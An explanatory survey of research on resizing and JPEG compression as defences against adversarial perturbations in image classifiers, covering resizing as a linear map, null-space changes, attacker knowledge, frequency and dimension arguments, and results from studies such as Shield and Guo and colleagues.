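# Resizing and compressing inputs as a defence against adversarial perturbations, and the vulnerabilities this creates

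## What resizing does to an input, and what an attacker knows

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", to a picture. Most classifiers accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, a neural network that researchers often use as a benchmark, takes 224×224 pixels, and Inception V3 takes 299×299, as Quiring, Klein and colleagues note in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. A photograph may well measure 2,240×2,240, or about five million pixels. VGG19 accepts only about fifty thousand, so software must first reduce the number of pixels by 99%. It usually does this by downsampling, which creates a smaller picture and computes each new pixel from some of the original pixels.

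Small deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier give a wrong answer, and resizing might remove those changes along with other fine detail. Researchers have therefore proposed resizing as a defence that takes little computation, along with lossy compression such as JPEG, which permanently discards detail to encode a picture in fewer bits. An evaluation of the proposal has to ask whether resizing spoils existing attacks, whether it makes a new attack harder for someone who knows about the resizing, and whether it makes a new kind of attack possible. These questions are separate because a defence can stop every existing attack and still give no protection against an attacker who plans for it.

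### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) gives the standard formal definition. The attacker has a picture x with its correct label, and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier give x + δ a different label. The size of δ must stay within a limit ε, called the perturbation budget, and every pixel of x + δ must stay within the legal range of brightness.

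There are two common ways to measure the size of a perturbation. Under the ℓ∞ measure, ε is the most that any single pixel may change. Under the ℓ2 measure, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Suppose a strip has four grey pixels with values 100, 120, 140 and 160 on a scale from 0 to 255. The change (+3, −3, +3, −3) has an ℓ∞ size of 3 and an ℓ2 size of √36 = 6. The change (+6, 0, 0, 0) has a size of 6 under both measures. An ℓ∞ limit of 4 therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 limit of 6 allows both.

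A common ℓ∞ budget is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, equate with 8/256, or about eight levels of brightness. Most people will not notice a change this small. The ℓ2 measure grows with the number of pixels. Changing every colour value of a 224×224 picture by 0.031 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12, and doing the same to the 2,240×2,240 photograph gives about 120. Some papers, including *Obfuscated Gradients*, divide out the number of pixels and so report much smaller figures. Interpreting an ℓ2 budget therefore requires knowing both the size of the picture and the convention used.

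Neither measure captures everything a real attacker might do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such budgets match real threats poorly. They give the example of malware, where the altered program must still work as malware but the change need not be small. They defend the budgets because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

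### Resizing as a linear map

Write the original pixels as one long column of numbers x, and the pixels of the small picture as a shorter column y. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, observe that all the common ways of resizing then take the form

y = Dx,

where D is a fixed table of numbers with one row for each output pixel. The row holds the weights with which the original pixels enter that output pixel. Most of the weights are zero. Libraries such as OpenCV and Pillow resize a picture horizontally first and then vertically, so it is enough to follow one row of pixels and then apply the same reasoning down the columns.

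The scale factor k is the number of original pixels, along one side, that correspond to one pixel of the small picture. Here k = 10. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, breaks the computation into four steps. The software first projects the output pixel back onto the original row. Counting from zero, output pixel n lands at position kn + (k − 1)/2, so the third output pixel (n = 2) lands at 24.5, halfway between original pixels 24 and 25. It then collects the original pixels within reach of that point, gives each a weight based on its distance, and adds up the weighted values. The rule that turns distance into weight is called the kernel, and resizing methods differ in which kernel they use.

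Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each block of ten and discards the other nine. The bilinear kernel is a triangle two pixels wide, so at position 24.5 it averages pixels 24 and 25. Bicubic resizing uses a curve four pixels wide, with small negative weights on the outer two pixels that help keep edges sharp. Area averaging takes the mean of all ten pixels.

In their simplest form, the bilinear and bicubic kernels keep the same width however large k is, so at k = 10 they skip most of the photograph's pixels. This causes aliasing, in which a fine pattern sampled too sparsely appears in the small image as a coarse pattern that the photograph doesn't contain. The usual remedy, anti-aliasing, stretches the kernel by a factor of k and rescales the weights so that they still add up to one. At k = 10, the bilinear kernel is then 20 pixels wide and the bicubic kernel 40. Neighbouring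 windows overlap, and every original pixel contributes to the small image.

| Method | Pixels read in one row at k = 10, fixed kernel | Share of the whole photograph | Pixels read in one row with anti-aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1% | no anti-aliased version |
| Bilinear | 2 (24–25) | 4% | 20 (15–34) |
| Bicubic | 4 (23–26) | 16% | 40 (5–44) |
| Area averaging | 10 (20–29) | 100% | already reads every pixel |

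The same method can fall in either column, depending on the library. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and found that OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 kept the bilinear and bicubic kernels fixed, while Pillow 6.0 widened both. Pillow's *Concepts* page still describes its bilinear filter as using all pixels that may contribute to the output. In torchvision, PyTorch's image package, the behaviour long depended on how the program stored the picture. According to the *Resize* documentation, Pillow images have always received anti-aliasing in bilinear and bicubic modes, but pictures stored as tensors (arrays of numbers) have received it by default only since version 0.17. Programmers can still switch it off for tensors, and the speed tests in *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) explicitly disable it in two libraries. Fixed kernels are therefore still in use, and an attacker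 can control the small image by changing only the few pixels that such a kernel reads.

### Changes that vanish

If an attacker adds a change δ to an image x and Dδ = 0, then D(x + δ) = Dx, so the classifier receives the same resized image as it would without the change. These changes make up the null space of D, and no model that sees only the resized image can detect them.

For example, shrinking the strip of four pixels to two by area averaging (k = 2) removes the alternating change (+3, −3, +3, −3), because each pair averages to zero. The concentrated change (+6, 0, 0, 0) survives as (+3, 0). Nearest-neighbour resizing that copies the first pixel of each pair instead keeps the alternating change at full strength, as (+3, +3), and discards any change to the second and fourth pixels.

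The kernel therefore determines which changes vanish, but some vanish with any kernel because D has fewer rows than columns. For the photograph, each colour channel has 5,017,600 original values and 50,176 output values, so the null space has at least 4,967,424 dimensions, or 99% of the total. This minimum also holds with anti-aliasing, which makes every pixel affect the output but still allows the effects of several changed pixels to cancel.

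In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) give the example of the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1), which vanishes under bicubic resizing with k = 2. One can check this by hand for the standard anti-aliased kernel, whose eight weights are −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, divided by 256. Over the middle four weights the pattern gives 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0. Over the first four it gives −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0. If the pattern starts on the correct pixel, the sum is also zero at every other position the kernel takes as it moves two pixels at a time. Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes it much more visible to a person and leaves the small picture unchanged. The one practical restriction is that stored pictures hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a null-space change is useful only if it fits into that range.

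Any perturbation splits into a part that D passes on and a part in the null space of D, which D removes. An attacker who doesn't know about D will usually use some of the perturbation budget on the part that D removes, which is why resizing might work as a defence. But an attacker who knows D can use the whole budget on the part that D passes on, or can use the null space to change what a person sees without changing what the model receives.

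### Resizing for convenience and resizing for defence

Most resizing is already in the image-processing pipeline for reasons unrelated to security. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), for example, resizes its images to give them all the same dimensions and to reduce computation.

Athalye and colleagues describe the general pattern of a defence that adds a step on purpose. It puts a preprocessor g in front of a trained classifier f and uses f(g(x)) in place of f(x), where g(x) looks much like x. Plain downsampling fits this pattern badly, since its output has the wrong size for a classifier that expects 224×224 pixels. Down-and-up resizing avoids this problem by shrinking the picture, say to 112×112, and enlarging it back to 224×224, which removes fine detail but keeps the dimensions. Because the enlarging step has only the shrunken picture Dx to work from,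 it can restore the number of pixels but not whatever D sent to zero. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes using the same operation as a detector, by comparing the picture before and after resizing.

Resizing can distort an experiment even when nobody is testing a defence. Experiments had traditionally assumed that an attacker can change the picture after preprocessing, but *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls it more realistic to assume that the attacker can change it only before. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that many earlier studies had fed adversarial pictures straight into the victim model, without its usual resizing and cropping. The attacks looked weaker once the paper's benchmark restored those steps.

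### What the attacker knows

Security researchers sort attackers by their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can typically only submit images and see the model's answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between.

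For a preprocessing defence, it matters just as much whether the attacker knows about the preprocessing. An unaware attacker targets the classifier without accounting for the resizing or compression step. An informed attacker knows about the step and designs the attack for the whole pipeline, which the literature calls an adaptive attack. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, but an attacker who knows the network completely can still count as unaware. For example, an experimenter may have every weight of the network, compute the best perturbation for f alone, and only then pass the result through g.

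Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using only the labels it returned. Without preprocessing, a standard attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.7 to cause an error. With a preprocessor, it needed 28.5, and neither careful tuning nor longer runs closed the gap. They then wrote a procedure that identifies the preprocessor, often from only a few hundred queries. An attack that used this information did about as well as one on the classifier without preprocessing. A defender may therefore be unable to keep the resizing secret. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

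The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, a network trained on adversarial examples had a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Several other defences fell to 0% at the same budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. Some studies, including one by Sitawarin and colleagues, instead report the average size of the smallest change that causes an error, where a larger number means a stronger defence.

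Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker's access to the model. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports eleven black-box attacks on eight models that classify ballots. Square Attack, which needs the model's confidence scores, did the most damage on five of the eight. Perturbations computed on one model and transferred to another mostly failed, so a single figure for "black-box robustness" would have hidden the difference between these attacks.

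The usual benchmark tool today is AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that it underlies the public ranking RobustBench. The collection is strong, but if the tester runs it on the classifier alone and resizes the pictures afterwards, the result only covers an attacker who doesn't know about the resizing. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations of that kind "of very limited utility".

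## Why discarding detail was expected to remove an attack

A defence that discards detail has to destroy the perturbation but leave the object recognisable. Researchers have offered three reasons why this might work: averaging neighbouring pixels cancels the perturbation, a smaller picture gives the attacker fewer values to change, and compression turns an altered picture back into the kind of photograph the network was trained on.

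### Averaging out the perturbation

Averaging cancels alternating changes in two dimensions, as it does along a strip of pixels. Area averaging with k = 2 replaces each 2×2 block with its mean, so it removes a checkerboard with +ε and −ε in the top row and −ε and +ε in the bottom row. If the attacker instead adds ε to all four pixels, the mean rises by ε and the whole change reaches the classifier. Both perturbations have an ℓ∞ size of ε and an ℓ2 size of 2ε, so the usual limits on perturbation size do not distinguish them.

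A perturbation with random signs falls in between. Of the 16 ways to choose four signs, 6 give a mean of zero, 8 give ±ε/2 and 2 give ±ε. The root-mean-square change is ε/2, and for blocks of k×k pixels it is ε/k, so shrinking a photograph tenfold in each dimension would leave about a tenth of the perturbation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so averaging changes the picture much less. If adversarial perturbations resemble random noise, downsampling should weaken the attack far more than it degrades the image.

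The Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture (low frequencies) to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). A uniform change in brightness has the lowest possible frequency, and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard has the highest. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. A common hypothesis was that adversarial perturbations have most of theirs in the high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) traces several proposals for JPEG as a defence to this hypothesis.

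They tested the hypothesis with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. They attacked every picture in a test set and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. Against an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations had about the same strength at every frequency. High frequencies therefore made up a much larger share of them than of a photograph, so the hypothesis was partly right. But halving each side of a picture keeps about a quarter of the frequencies, and hence about a quarter of such a perturbation's energy, which matches the ε/2 for random signs. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, the perturbations had a spectrum like that of natural images, so shrinking the picture should remove much less of them.

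These spectra describe only the perturbations that PGD found. To test others, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and an ImageNet network behaved similarly. An attacker who can't use high frequencies can therefore use lower ones, so Yin and colleagues did not expect JPEG, or any other method based on removing high frequencies, to withstand a worst-case attack.

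Classifiers also use fine detail. When the same researchers trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures, a network given little more than blobs of colour reached 30% accuracy, but one given only high-frequency detail, nearly invisible to people, reached 50%. A milder filter that removed high frequencies lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 76% to 71% on ImageNet and from 96% to 92% on CIFAR-10.

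In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested attacks limited to low frequencies. One version used only the lowest 128×128 of the 299×299 frequencies in an ImageNet picture, about 18% of the total. Because having fewer options to search could itself affect the result, they ran the same attack with high, middle and randomly chosen frequencies. The low-frequency version did best of the four throughout.

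The main targets were the top four defences from a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each defence put a preprocessing step, such as random resizing or smoothing, in front of an adversarially trained network. Against these defences, low-frequency perturbations were much more effective than unrestricted ones, and the preprocessing gave almost no extra protection against them. The unrestricted attack did better on an undefended network, which suggests that high frequencies are a weakness that is easy to exploit, but not the only one. At the competition's limit of 16/255, people could see the low-frequency perturbations but not unrestricted ones of the same ℓ∞ size. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that a similar attack also got past JPEG compression and coarse rounding of pixel values.

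### Giving the attacker fewer values to change

Cancellation helps mainly against an attacker who doesn't know about the averaging. An argument from the number of inputs would, if correct, apply to an informed attacker too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the weights are w, a perturbation δ moves the score by w·δ. An attacker who may change each value by ε does best by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. The score then moves by

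ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. No value changes by more than ε, but all the small effects push the same way. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.001 and ε is 0.031, the attacker can move the score by 4.7. A 112×112 picture has 37,632 values, so with the same average weight and ε the attacker can move the score by only 1.2.

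Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28×28 images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They proposed that neural networks are linear enough for the same reasoning to apply. A single-step attack based on this assumption made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

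The assumption of linearity holds only approximately. A network built from common components consists of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version tends to cross more of these pieces than a path in a random direction does. The paper argues that this refutes the linear explanation, but a function made of many linear pieces can still be nearly linear overall. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) found that a linear approximation closely predicted the vulnerability of trained networks.

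Several proposed defences reduce the dimension of the input. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which a dataset varies most. *The Dimension Effect on Adversarial Learning Phenomena* (Leibovitz, 2020), a master's thesis, cites high dimension as the reason to try resizing, principal component analysis and various filters, and concludes that no single method suits every case.

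*Combatting Adversarial Examples With Discretization of Pixels*, a course project by avmaharaj, describes its aim as reducing the dimensionality of the input, but it kept every pixel and allowed each one only 16 levels of brightness, which leaves the dimension n unchanged. Sixteen evenly spaced levels are 17 apart on the usual 0–255 scale. If an attacker raises many pixels by 8, rounding undoes the change in roughly half of them and turns it into a jump of 17 in the rest, so the average rise is still about 8.

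The calculation for 224×224 and 112×112 pictures also used the same average weight for both sizes, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the average weight grows as the picture shrinks. Before training, engineers usually give a neuron with more inputs smaller weights, so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer. With d inputs, a typical weight is about 1/√d in size, so the sizes of all d weights add up to about √d. Halving each side of a picture should then halve the attacker's influence, rather than cut it to a quarter as in the simpler calculation.

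The proof covers a broad class of networks. It assumes that the weights are random, with a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, that weights in different layers are independent, and that weights within a neuron are uncorrelated. It also assumes that each ReLU, a unit that passes positive signals and blocks negative ones, blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. These assumptions fit untrained networks well but not trained ones, and the proof excludes residual networks such as the popular ResNets.

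They therefore tested trained networks experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the networks' sensitivity to small input changes grew in proportion to √d, as the theory predicted. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size but reduced accuracy somewhat.

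Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. Ordinary classifiers became much easier to attack as the digits grew, but the researchers proved that larger digits are not inherently harder to defend. If a change of ℓ2 size ε is enough to fool every possible classifier of the original digits with some probability, then a change of size bε is enough for the enlarged digits, and the reverse also holds. One direction follows from averaging each block, which recovers the original digit and divides the ℓ2 size of any perturbation by at least b. A classifier that withstands changes of size ε on small digits can therefore be used to withstand changes of size bε on large ones. As the theorem predicts, the perturbation that adversarially trained networks could tolerate doubled from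 28×28 to 56×56 digits, and doubled again at 112×112.

Enlarged digits are the best case for resizing because the extra pixels are copies, so averaging them loses no information. Real photographs contain more information at higher resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues adversarially trained models on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256×256 and at smaller sizes. The 256×256 versions gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the smaller ones.

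Some theorists have asked whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. Shafahi and colleagues treat a picture as a point in a cube with one axis for each pixel value. Suppose the classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the cube, and the probability density of that class never exceeds U. Then a random picture from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

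1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected the formula to this form. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. An ε of 1 is a tiny change, about a twelfth of the ℓ2 size that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 allows in a 224×224 picture.

But U equals 1 only if the class consists of uniform random noise. In photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other and the images occupy a tiny part of the cube, so U can be so large that the formula guarantees nothing. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related objection. Such proofs show that most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but natural images might all lie near the middle. Proofs of this kind continue to appear, including one for convolutional networks with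 random weights in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025).

Shafahi and colleagues attribute vulnerability more to the data than to its dimension. They compared CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 values, with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues say compressing data to fewer dimensions could still improve robustness if U does not rise much and accuracy does not fall. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which studies an artificial task with two concentric spheres, attributes vulnerability in that task to the small share of ordinary inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

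Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the most direct test on real pictures. They shrank photographs of food and vegetable seeds, along with AI-generated images, to four sizes and trained separate classifiers at each size. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool a classifier on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table shows some of their results for 30 kinds of food, converted to root-mean-square changes in brightness levels out of 255.

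| Classifier | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Classifier based on CLIP | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Smaller pictures required larger perturbations. From 400×400 to 64×64, the required perturbation grew about 2.4 to 2.8 times in these rows and nearly fivefold for the most robust classifiers of AI-generated images, while the √d rule predicts a factor of 6.25. Adversarial training made a bigger difference than size. An adversarially trained network at 400×400 tolerated twice as large a perturbation as an ordinary one at 64×64. The classifiers for smaller pictures also tended to be less accurate on unattacked pictures.

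The number of values entering the network cannot be the whole explanation. CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, receives every picture at 224×224, so in the last row only the attacker's picture changed size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also estimated how tightly the image classes cluster, and found the clustering too tight for the theorem above to be useful. They leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

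The researchers attacked these classifiers at the image size they were trained on. Shrinking and re-enlarging images before they reach an existing network is different. For a linear classifier, averaging each 2×2 block of pixels and copying the mean back into all four has the same effect as replacing the block's four weights with their average. This reduces ‖w‖₁, and with it the attacker's influence, only where weights in a block have opposite signs. Where the signs agree, the attacker's influence is unchanged.

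### Making the picture resemble the training data

A classifier learns only from the kinds of pictures in its training set. Goodfellow and colleagues compare it to a Potemkin village, a façade that works on ordinary inputs but fails on improbable ones. If adversarial pictures are improbable, a defender might repair them by making them more like ordinary photographs.

JPEG compression is a natural candidate for this defence because ImageNet's photographs are already JPEG files. The format divides a picture into 8×8 blocks, writes each block as a sum of 64 waves, and rounds each wave's strength to a multiple of a fixed step, which is generally larger for finer waves. A decompressed photograph can therefore contain only certain combinations of wave strengths. A perturbation moves the picture away from these combinations, and compressing the picture again rounds it to a nearby combination, which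 may be the original.

At quality 75, JPEG's standard brightness table sets a rounding step of 8 for the wave that represents a block's average brightness and 50 for the finest wave. A checkerboard of ±3 changes the finest wave by about 20, and it changes every wave by less than half its step. If the picture was already a JPEG with the same settings and block positions, all the waves round back to their old values and the perturbation disappears. A uniform change of +3 changes the average-brightness wave by 24, which is exactly three steps, so it survives intact.

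In practice, compressed pictures rarely match the training data so well. Training software usually resizes and crops a photograph after decompressing it, so the network's inputs no longer have the original block structure. Compressing them again can make them less like the training data. Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on unattacked pictures at five strengths of JPEG compression and found that, on average, it fell from 96% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 66% on ImageNet. A defender can reduce this mismatch by training on compressed pictures. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) trained some of their networks on transformed images.

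Guo and colleagues took the idea of returning to ordinary photographs further with image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from 5×5 patches chosen from a collection of a million patches of unaltered photographs. They reasoned that real patches are unlikely to contain the structures found in adversarial images. However, the software chooses each patch for its similarity to the attacked picture, so the perturbation can still influence the choice.

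A deeper objection is that perturbations may exploit the same patterns that networks use to recognise ordinary photographs. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions in image space along which the boundary between two classes curves most sharply. Moving a picture along one of these directions adds a faint pattern to it. One such pattern, a mild diamond striping, made a network label a deer as a frog, and it worked on other pictures largely regardless of what they showed. The network relied on the same directions to classify unaltered images correctly. Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these patterns cannot make it more robust without making it less accurate.

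## How resizing and compression fare against an attacker who ignores them

Between 2016 and 2018, several groups tested compression and resizing on adversarial pictures, and most reported large gains in accuracy. The researchers computed a perturbation for the network alone, passed the altered picture through the preprocessing step, and counted how often the network then gave the correct label. Apart from a few cases identified below, the attacker in these tests is therefore unaware of the preprocessing.

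Most of the studies use the same attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and iterative FGSM repeats its step several times. DeepFool treats the network as linear, moves the picture just across the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses numerical optimisation to find a change with a small ℓ2 size that still alters the label. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that works, while FGSM changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed.

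### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG was an obvious candidate because almost every computer can already run it. In *Defending AI with JPEG Compression*, Das (2017) adds that the format discards detail people barely notice, and that adversarial perturbations are mostly invisible too.

A JPEG encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. The brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. This conversion loses no information except through rounding.

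The encoder then shrinks the two colour channels, usually by averaging each 2×2 block, because people see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour. This is downsampling with k = 2. It reduces each block of four pixels from 12 values to 6, with four for brightness and one for each colour channel.

Next, the encoder uses the discrete cosine transform to express each 8×8 block of each channel as a sum of waves, which a decoder can reverse almost exactly. Most of the loss comes from quantisation, when the encoder rounds the strengths of the waves, many of the fine ones to zero. The encoder then packs the rounded numbers into a file without further loss.

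A quality setting from 1 to 100 controls the size of the rounding steps. Lowering it from 75 to 20 makes most steps about five times as large. At quality 100 every step is 1, so quantisation does very little, but an encoder may still shrink the colour channels.

Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard of +6 and −6 to only the blue values. This changes the brightness by about ±0.7 and one of the colour channels by ±3. Averaging the colour channels over 2×2 blocks removes the colour change and leaves only the faint change in brightness. Most of this perturbation therefore disappears before quantisation, whatever the quality setting.

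### Recompressing attacked pictures

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, on the ImageNet validation set. They scaled each image, cropped it to 221×221 pixels, attacked it with FGSM and compressed the result at JPEG quality 75. The network's accuracy on unattacked images was 58%.

| FGSM budget ε (brightness levels out of 255) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
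|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

JPEG compression reversed much of the damage from the smallest perturbation. In one example, OverFeat labelled a photograph of a lizard "agama" with 99% probability. After a perturbation of one brightness level, it gave "rock crab" a probability of 93%. Compressing the altered picture brought "agama" back to 96%. Compression mostly failed to undo perturbations of five and ten levels, although even the largest was barely visible to an untrained eye. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that JPEG was "far from a solution".

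They also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked as well. For each attacked picture, they took the changes JPEG had made to the pixels, shuffled them into random positions and added them to the picture. Accuracy at ε = 1 fell from 23% to 7%, whereas real compression had raised it to 48%. The benefit therefore depended on where JPEG made its changes, though the researchers could not yet explain why these changes reversed small perturbations.

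Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues varied the JPEG quality setting in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017). They trained one small network on CIFAR-10 and another on a German traffic sign dataset, and attacked both with FGSM and DeepFool. Stronger compression removed more of the attacks' effect up to a point. After that, the attacks succeeded more often again, probably because the compression itself was causing misclassifications. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains just 16 JPEG blocks.

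On CIFAR-10, the steepest fall in DeepFool's success came at quality 100, where quantisation does almost nothing. The researchers suggested that DeepFool was mainly changing the colour channels, which JPEG had shrunk. They did not test this directly, but the explanation fits how JPEG treats the blue checkerboard.

DeepFool is also fragile because it searches for the smallest possible change. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 points, and the attack reduces that lead by 10.1. If compression removes 2% of the attack's effect, the reduction falls to 9.9 and the correct label returns. If the attack had reduced the lead by 20, it would still work after losing almost half its effect.

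To allow stronger compression without losing accuracy, Das and colleagues retrained each network on compressed pictures, a procedure they called vaccination. They produced nine versions, each trained at a different quality setting from 100 down to 20, and had each version classify the picture at all nine settings. The most common of the 81 answers became the final label.

FGSM cut the original CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 83% to 29%, and DeepFool cut it to 27%. On the same attacked pictures, the ensemble scored 80% under FGSM and 83% under DeepFool. For traffic signs, where the FGSM budget was four times as large, the ensemble raised accuracy from 41% to 73% under FGSM and from 68% to 92% under DeepFool. Part of this gain came from changing the network, since the attacker computed the perturbations for the original network and the ensemble consisted of retrained versions of it.

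Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) later ran a larger study in *Shield*, testing a ResNet-v2 50 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner reduced its accuracy to around 10%, and ordinary JPEG compression removed up to 98% of DeepFool's effect. They kept both perturbations at the minimal size the attacks produced, which favours any defence that removes even a little of the perturbation.

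Their full system, Shield, compressed each 8×8 block at a random quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 and passed the picture to an ensemble of retrained networks. It did about as well as ordinary JPEG against DeepFool and better against larger FGSM perturbations. They expected the random qualities and the rounding inside JPEG to hinder an informed attacker, but *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that attackers had bypassed JPEG compression entirely by using a differentiable version of it. The compression could also be fast, because dedicated video hardware in Intel processors could compress pictures up to 24 times faster than the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

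*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the later format, JPEG2000, defended better than JPEG against FGSM and its iterative version, especially at high compression. The paper attributed the gain mainly to the suppression of high frequencies. Low-frequency perturbations would mostly survive this.

### Five transformations on ImageNet

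Guo and colleagues compared five preprocessing steps on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 network with 76% accuracy on unattacked pictures. They ran FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner at several strengths, measured as the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the picture. Unlike the Shield researchers, they enlarged the Carlini–Wagner perturbations beyond the minimum needed to fool the network.

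The simplest steps were JPEG compression at quality 75 and reducing each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels. Cropping averaged the network's predictions over 30 random 90×90 squares from each 224×224 picture, each enlarged to 224×224. Each square covers 16% of the picture, and enlarging it about 2.5 times changes the scale and position of any perturbation it contains.

Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and reconstructs a smooth picture from them. The software looks for the picture z that minimises

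‖z − x‖₂ over the kept values + 0.03 · TV(z),

where x is the attacked picture and TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first term keeps z close to the surviving values, and the second penalises fine variation. The fifth step was image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of unaltered photographs.

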